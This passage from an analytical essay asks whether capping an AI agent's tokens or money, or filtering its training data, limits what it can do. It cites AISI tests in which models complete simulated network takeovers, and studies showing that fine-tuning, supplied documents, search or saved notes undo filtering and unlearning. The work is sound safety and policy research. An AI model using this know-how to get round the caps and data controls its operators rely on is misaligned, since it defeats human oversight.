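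An expert knows what to ask, can often recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so a null result for novices may not apply to experts. It may not apply to newer models either, because the participants used models from mid-2025 that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues cite a later specialised system that makes far fewer errors with genetic sequences. They also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone connects a model to tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools could supply some of the skill that the novices lacked.

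The participants may not have made full use of the models either. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra use alone would probably not have been enough to improve their results.

The researchers made the work easier than it would be elsewhere by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking participants to join the steps into one continuous procedure. An agent that had to arrange all of this through hired people would need to pay for equipment and many weeks of labour, both of which would count towards a cap on money or time.

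### How much the record leaves to be done

For physical systems, this evidence suggests that public documents contain many of the hard-won general lessons but lack much of the detail needed for a particular action. In a hypothetical example of how general and specific knowledge combine, one of a power company's 10,000 spans of line is close to failing, and an inspector has time to visit 100. If the inspector chooses spans at random, the chance of finding the failing one is 1%.

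Old inquiries suggest checking places where trees grow quickly. This narrows the search to 500 spans and gives the inspector a 20% chance of finding the right one, 20 times the chance from picking spans at random. The company's maintenance records narrow the list to 50, and the inspector is then certain to find it. In the terms of the combination lock, the public lesson provides about 4.3 bits and the private records another 3.3.

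These numbers are invented, and the balance between general and local knowledge depends on how uniform the systems are. Each stretch of power line has its own trees, and the flows through a grid change by the hour. But the millions of computers that crashed in July 2024 were all running a program with the same miscount, so knowledge of one applied to the rest. The same was true of the servers that shared the Apache prime. With standard software, a published document can contain both the general lesson and the local details, and an agent that has learned both needs less live search, which leaves less for a cap to limit.

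Uniformity also helps the defender. CrowdStrike could protect millions of computers from the same fault within weeks by changing its own software, whereas each utility has to keep trimming its own trees.

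## Tests of AI agents under fixed budgets

Rerunning the laboratory trial with sixteen weeks instead of eight would take another 153 novices. Software agents are much easier to test, because testers can count every token an agent uses and give it the same task again with a larger budget.

Testers can vary one model's budget to measure how much the agent still depends on work it does while deployed. They can also give different models the same deployment budget to measure how much more an agent can do after further training. A newer model may know more, reason better or waste fewer tokens, so comparing models can't show on its own how much of the gain came from stored knowledge.

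### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

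In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed the first simulated network in six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Ten runs are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as reliable as the older one. But it also completed a second simulated network in three of ten runs, which the older checkpoint had never done.

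AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The cap of 100,000 tokens in Ye and Tan's example is 300 times smaller, so it would have stopped every one of these runs long before the end. Whatever the models had learned in training, they still had to use tokens to explore this particular network, act on what they found and recover from mistakes.

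Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and did not penalize the agent for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

### What a larger budget adds

AISI also tested agents on a collection of shorter cybersecurity tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. With the 50 million token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a cap of $100 per run would have stopped none of them.

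Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 289 software and security tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. A task that takes a person ten times as long took an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Because this pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens.

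In other subjects the budget can matter much less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than testers usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
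|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

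A budget 625 times as large made almost no difference on HealthBench, where the models had no tools and had to answer from what they already knew. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that knowledge may have been the limit, although the automatic grader or the test's set-up could also explain the result. If knowledge was the limit, a cap of 16,000 tokens leaves nearly all of a model's medical ability intact, as we would expect if the objection to deployment caps is right.

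Models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but larger budgets still raised their scores, by 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they were not. Agents rarely get such feedback outside fields such as programming, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

Many agents stopped making progress before they used up their tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar limit in agents that were assigned to improve another model by training it further. In a test on school mathematics, the agent made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks that needed a strategy the agent didn't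 start with, it used extra tokens to refine its existing plan and didn't find a better one. For such tasks, what the agent already knows matters more than the size of the cap, so an agent that starts with the right strategy may succeed even under a small cap.

Returns also diminish when agents keep improving. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all four improved throughout. Beyond a certain point, however, starting a fresh attempt helped more than extending the current one. As with the Erdős problems, the number of runs therefore matters as well as the cap on each. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expects agents' scores on most current tasks to level off sooner than people's as spending rises. Halving a large budget may therefore lower an agent's score less than a person's.

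### What newer models do with the same budget

To compare models released at different times, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter security tasks. Under this cap, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt under the same cap. AISI estimates that each of these would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

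McFadyen and colleagues examined where such gains come from. They used the same scaffolding, prompts and budgets for three successive models from each company, and added AISI's results on its shorter security tasks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and did so more reliably on all but HealthBench. On four benchmarks they used significantly fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam there was no clear reduction. Newer models therefore got more from the same budget mostly by solving tasks that older models couldn't, and less by using fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already solve.

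The scaffolding stayed the same, so it can't explain these gains, but it makes a large difference in other tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two kinds of scaffolding, or harnesses, on the same OpenAI models. Under the default time limit, agents using OpenAI's Codex scored much higher than agents using Terminus-2. A longer limit closed most of the gap, which suggests that Terminus-2 scored lower mainly because it was slower. An operator who switches to a faster harness and keeps the old time limit has in effect loosened the cap, even though the model is the same.

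Developers can also train a model to work within a particular cap. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers trained models from three families while cutting off their reasoning at a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose for budgets near that number but stopped improving at larger ones. As in the board game Hex, extra training made up for less computation during use, but here the models lost some of their ability to benefit from more computation.

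Some agents still manage their budgets badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable tools that take few resources to run. Many ran out of tokens, and some produced substantially better work when the researchers let them continue. Another agent concluded that a job involving millions of items had only 49, handed in 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A successor that avoided such mistakes would achieve more under the same cap, even if it knew nothing more about the task.

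### Giving the agent the missing knowledge

A more direct way to measure the value of knowledge is to give the same model more information and change nothing else. Fang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on 15 known software flaws in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions and 7%, or one flaw, without them. For an agent guessing the combination to a lock, the same improvement would require a cap about 13 times as large.

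Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and the agent succeeded on nine of them when given the descriptions. Text supplied at run time could therefore substitute for knowledge the model had no chance to learn in training. It is less certain that knowledge from training could substitute for supplied text, because the model would have to recall the right description and recognise that it applies, whereas GPT-4 was given the right one.

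GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *RangeFactory* (2026) reports a similar comparison with four recent models. The study used 1,148 simulated networks and gave the agent one of three levels of information about the task. Moving from the lowest level to the middle one made only a modest difference. The highest level substantially improved all four models' results, but the best model still failed on nearly half of the networks.

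When agents had the highest level of information, their success rates fell by only around ten percentage points as the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50. The information may have let them skip much of the work of exploring the extra machines. They still had to complete a long series of steps, and a deployment cap can limit that work.

### Puzzles that make stored knowledge less useful

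François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through prior knowledge and training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

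The price of a high score on this test has fallen sharply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle and 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% at $0.17 per puzzle. A cap of $1 per puzzle would have ruled out both o3 runs but not the Gemini run.

Part of this improvement may have come from training, as Chollet's argument suggests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how training could do this. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few new ones require much search during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3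 model that used the test's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it.

ARC Prize's contests show how entrants respond to a strict deployment cap. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The winners of the 2025 contest scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The $50 limit covered the training they did during the test, but not their earlier work generating artificial puzzles and training the model on them.

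ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes preparation harder. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games, and made the private games differ from the public ones. An agent may take up to five times as many actions on a level as a typical person, but reasoning between actions doesn't count as an action. The score depends on the square of the agent's efficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level gets 25% of the credit.

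When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because ARC Prize changed the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8 to encourage models to carry notes forward from one move to the next, and it didn't retest the earlier models.

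Spending rose along with the scores. Opus 4.8's run cost over $10,000 for 55 games, or more than $180 per game, while Astra's cost about $26,100, or $475 per game. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a fixed sum of money bought more. Still, scores can rise very quickly on tasks where stored facts should be of little use. Better reasoning probably explains much of the rise, though practice on similar games may have helped, as it seems to have with the earlier puzzles.

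The foundation also tested Astra with a harness called the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra then scored 99.9%, and the run cost only about $18,800, or $342 per game. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with this harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. Where Astra succeeded with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. The model was the same in both tests, so its training cannot explain the difference.

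Scaffolding can also contain knowledge. Researchers developed a harness using a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that the model could play such games if people supplied the right strategy. In that case, people searched for the strategy beforehand and stored it in the program around the model, so a count of training computation would not include it.

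### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

For the best models in AISI's analysis of larger budgets, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the security tasks they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. Cutting the cap by a factor of 20 would therefore shorten the tasks by a factor of about seven.

Newer models can make up for such a cut. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's estimate that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the length of these tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days. At that rate, new models would recover a factor of seven in about six to eight months. To keep the length constant, an operator would have to cut the cap by about two thirds with every doubling.

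With a cap of 50 million tokens, the doubling took only 40 to 50 days, because newer models make better use of large budgets. A large cap may therefore become less restrictive faster than a small one. These rates come from a few models and one set of tasks. The longest task in the set was 12 hours in May, so a length of 14 hours may be an extrapolation. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, so an operator can't assume that the tokens needed for every action will fall at the average rate.

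It is harder to tell how much of the loosening comes from stored knowledge. Goemans (2026) separates advances in the base model from gains that come from more inference compute or better surrounding systems. This helps in deciding what to regulate, but a better base model may have improved in knowledge, reasoning or both. Researchers could separate these by giving an old and a new model the same full description of a task. The new model's advantage was probably knowledge if the gap between them nearly disappeared, and more likely reasoning or skill at carrying out the steps if the gap remained. Tasks that depend on facts published after both models' knowledge cutoffs would provide a further check.

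An operator can detect that a cap has loosened without settling this question. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance across a range of budgets, and the operator can include the budget it allows and repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes. A cap in dollars also loosens whenever the price of a token falls, although it can tighten when a new model costs more, as Astra did in the tests on Erdős's problems.

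## Experiments that keep knowledge out of a model

If a resource cap constrains each new model less, an operator could also try to limit what the model knows. Writers on AI safety proposed this more than ten years ago. Researchers have since trained language models from scratch, leaving part of the written record out of the training data, and measured what the models could still do.

### Stunting and knowledge metering

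The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name stunting, which means deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, one way to stunt an AI is to restrict its information. Bostrom cautioned that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

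One member of the reading group proposed forbidding an AI certain subjects, including chip design and programming languages, and filtering out every line of code. They guessed that a moderately superintelligent AI that escaped onto the internet would then need several weeks to learn hacking. If so, the AI would have to do that learning during deployment, where a cap on time or computation could stop it.

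Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, worked out a fuller scheme. He assumed that developers already had AI systems able to build better ones, but couldn't interpret what was inside them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Have the AI build the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner leaves them out.
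2. Teach copies of this learner from material that people have selected and checked, with one narrow speciality for each copy. Drexler calls this knowledge metering.
3. Shrink each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its speciality requires.
4. Start every task from the same checkpoint, so that nothing a specialist learns during one task carries over to the next.
5. Connect specialists for work that none can do alone. In an engineering system, one might discuss requirements with the user while others generate designs and test them in simulation.

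Drexler calls the first step distillation. It keeps the ability to learn and discards the knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the distillation that produced the chess network.

He expects ignorance to last because some facts are accidents of history. However intelligent a system is, it can't work out the vocabulary of Chinese or English without seeing any of the language. He is less confident about everyday information about the world, because how much a system could infer from it "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also warns that people could combine safe specialists into a dangerous system.

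Current language models acquire their general abilities and their knowledge from the same pretraining, so nobody has a learner with the abilities but not the knowledge. Experimenters have instead removed text about a particular subject from the training data.

### Filtering hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without material related to biological weapons. They then tested the models for fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

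O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document containing at least two of those terms then went to a small classifier, which judged whether the document really concerned the subject. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training.

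The standard multiple-choice test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also had the models rate each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, although they acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that such tests miss.

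They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has the text. The text may cost more, because the collection of data sets and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues drew on cost over $200,000 to make.

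Fine-tuning is mainly a concern when anyone can download the weights. An agent running on a company's servers can't normally retrain its own model, and a five-dollar budget wouldn't cover a training run. For a capped agent, what the model can infer and what it can read matter more.

Filtering had a smaller effect at Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data, which lowered its score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by a third. That margin was already small, so this is a weak test of how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly, but stricter filtering began to damage performance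 in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier that did best at sorting artificial test documents, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, did not help filter real training text. When they added it as a second check, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

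Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers filtered the training data of the models that agents use. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weights model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about such work.

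### Finer filters and unlearning

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. When trained on token-filtered data, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with one-thirtieth of the computation for document filtering.

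Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. RMU, a widely used method, scrambles the internal signals that text on the unwanted subject produces and leaves other signals alone. It works well until somebody fine-tunes the model. Rathi and Radford needed a thirteenth as many tokens of medical text to undo RMU as to undo token filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that another method, circuit breaking, quickly lost its effect even when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights.

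In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. It shows how far each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answers, rose above that of an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one.

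| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, recovery took about two million tokens of text, about 20 times the 100,000 needed with document filtering alone. Even so, two million tokens is only about 20 short books. These figures probably overstate how fast medical knowledge returns, since a model can get better at predicting articles partly by learning their style. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one when fine-tuning ended.

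### What a model can work out unaided

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones in medicine as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models improved with size, but more slowly. If Bostrom's objection applied to these models, larger ones should have filled in more of what the filter removed, narrowing the gap.

Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein sequence models, which they trained with and without proteins from viruses. They also found that models trained without proteins labelled as viral still became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their improvement was 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement (95% interval, 13% to 60%). The filtered models could have learned from close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms,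 which remained in the training data.

Models trained only on old text are a broader test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They showed models of this kind some example Python programs and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 tries at each problem. This is close to the reading group's idea of an AI that has never seen code.

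The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models got larger. The models could not supply historical facts from after their training data ends, as Drexler would expect. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

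But Bostrom was worried about strong systems, and these models are weak. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes another model trained on old text, which has only 3.3 billion parameters. Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far below current systems.

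GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that stronger models can infer much more, at least when they can experiment. A model can test a guess about a game by making a move, but it needs some source of outside information to test a guess about which factory supplies a particular valve.

A model can infer facts from clues in its training text, even if the text never states them. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various named ones, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in this way from harmless documents that pass a filter.

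It is also hard to confirm that a finished model lacks particular knowledge. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet talkie has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff points to a leak, but the test can miss leaks because a model may fail to answer questions about an event that was in its training text.

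*Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses a less direct test on a model trained on classical Chinese up to 1840. It measures how well the model predicts each year's entries in historical chronicles. The model predicted entries from after the cutoff less well, but so did models of older text whose training data didn't stop in 1840. Someone checking a data cap would therefore need to inspect the training text as well as test the model.

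### Why choke points are harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

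Hazardous biology suits a word filter because a document that uses several of the field's specialized terms is probably about that field. Knowledge of choke points has no distinctive vocabulary. The lesson that trees can bring down a power grid appears in official inquiries, engineering textbooks, court cases and local news, in words that also occur in millions of unrelated documents. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 8% of documents even though it covered only one area of biology. A list containing "supplier", "port" and "outage" would remove much of what a model learns about engineering and economics.

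Filtering is less effective against facts that are repeated often. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the documents that contain a certain fact. If the fact appears in 100 documents, one gets through, and the model may never learn it. If it appears in 100,000, a thousand get through, which is about as many repetitions as Allen-Zhu and Li's small models needed to store facts at their full capacity. A filter can therefore keep out a rare laboratory technique but have almost no effect on common engineering knowledge. Even fragments of text can be enough to teach a model a basic skill. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

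Filters also judge documents one at a time. None of the articles that Swanson connected would have appeared to describe a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, and a paper on giving away free samples doesn't appear to describe a method for finding the most important points in a network. To catch such combinations, the developer would have to search for them first, using its own resources.

Some knowledge of choke points is easier to remove. A table of the coordinates and capacities of a country's substations is easy to recognise and appears in few places, and a model can't infer its contents without training on it. A data cap could therefore keep many local details out of a model even if the model still learned general lessons.

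### The costs of ignorance

A model without medical knowledge is no use to a patient. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The filtered models also do worse in neighbouring subjects, as the biology column in the table shows, but more distant abilities hold up surprisingly well. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computation, and the two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

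Removing knowledge of choke points would interfere more with legitimate work, because the people who protect a system need the same knowledge as anyone who might damage it. An agent that plans maintenance for a power company should know what caused the 2003 blackout in North America. If the developer has filtered the inquiry reports out of the training data, the agent may not prioritize the lines with trees growing under them.

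A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be poor at screening requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token filtering refused twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the rest. The model with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusing only requires the model to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. The filtered models had difficulty distinguishing between two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease. A monitoring system built on such a model might recognise that an order for laboratory supplies concerned biology but be unable to tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one.

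O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running the model itself could reduce these drawbacks by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. This would work because a model can use information it never learned in training, which is also the main weakness of a data cap.

### Reading what training left out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use knowledge supplied in the prompt by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstract, but no defence worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the models.

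Reading costs much less than retraining. An abstract takes up a few hundred tokens, so the 100,000-token budget in Ye and Tan's example has room for a couple of hundred. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover for a few cents what the developer spent a lot of money to remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, also warns that online search limits what any change to training can guarantee. The agent still has to find the right document and recognise its importance, and that work counts towards a deployment cap.

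O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little to the danger. This is a fair reply when the worry is a person asking a chatbot for help. It doesn't apply to an agent that acts on its own, because the agent both finds the information and uses it.

A data cap on the model therefore limits the agent only if the operator also limits what the agent can read while it runs, including web pages, files, messages from other agents and user prompts. Adamczewski and Bloom's offline library of mathematics papers was a limit of this kind. Drexler's checkpoint also matters here, because if an agent can save notes, a hundred runs under a small cap can gradually assemble what no single run could find.

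Limiting the quantity of information would do little. The note that revealed the lock's combination contained under eight bits of useful information, less than it takes to store a single word. The operator has to filter by content, as the developer does, but for one job instead of the whole web. A translation agent can work without a map of the power grid, but an agent that schedules grid repairs needs one, so the operator has to rely on limiting what that agent can do with the map, such as how many lines it may take out of service at once.

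## What rules on training compute and data count, and what they miss

Laws in the European Union, California and New York identify the most powerful AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. These laws therefore count some of the search that happens before deployment, but their rules on which operations to include leave out a good deal of earlier search.

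### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

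A model above the threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold because of what it can do. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't allow a developer to argue that safeguards have made the model safe. A promise to run the model only under a small deployment cap would therefore presumably fail as a defence, although the cap could still help the developer meet its duties.

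California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than the European one, at 10²⁶ operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, puts the training compute of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, between the European and American thresholds. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers above the threshold to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenues over $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

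New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident. Its current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size, because none of these thresholds is a maximum. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by inspecting models, restricting their access to the European market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

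### What counts towards a threshold

The Commission's guidelines give the most detailed counting rules. They aren't binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions listed in the guidelines. The American laws state what counts in one sentence, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens successful answers) or other material change.

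| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model) | Counts, including discarded text | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
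| Research that helps only by teaching people something | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Under the rule on discarded text, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. The final model also benefits when a laboratory runs a thousand small experiments to find a better training method, but the computation in those experiments doesn't count, because only the researchers learned from it.

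The European Commission points out that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer that collects pages from the web can't tell how much computation went into writing each one.

A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, the company can use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for further training without taking on those duties, which is over three times the threshold for a new model.

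Under the rules on data, European developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on and have a policy for complying with copyright law. That policy may keep some texts out of a model because of who owns them, regardless of what they contain. Compute thresholds take account of the quantity of text, since training compute rises with the number of training tokens, but a token of advertising adds as much to the total as a token from an accident inquiry.

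### Counting a distilled model

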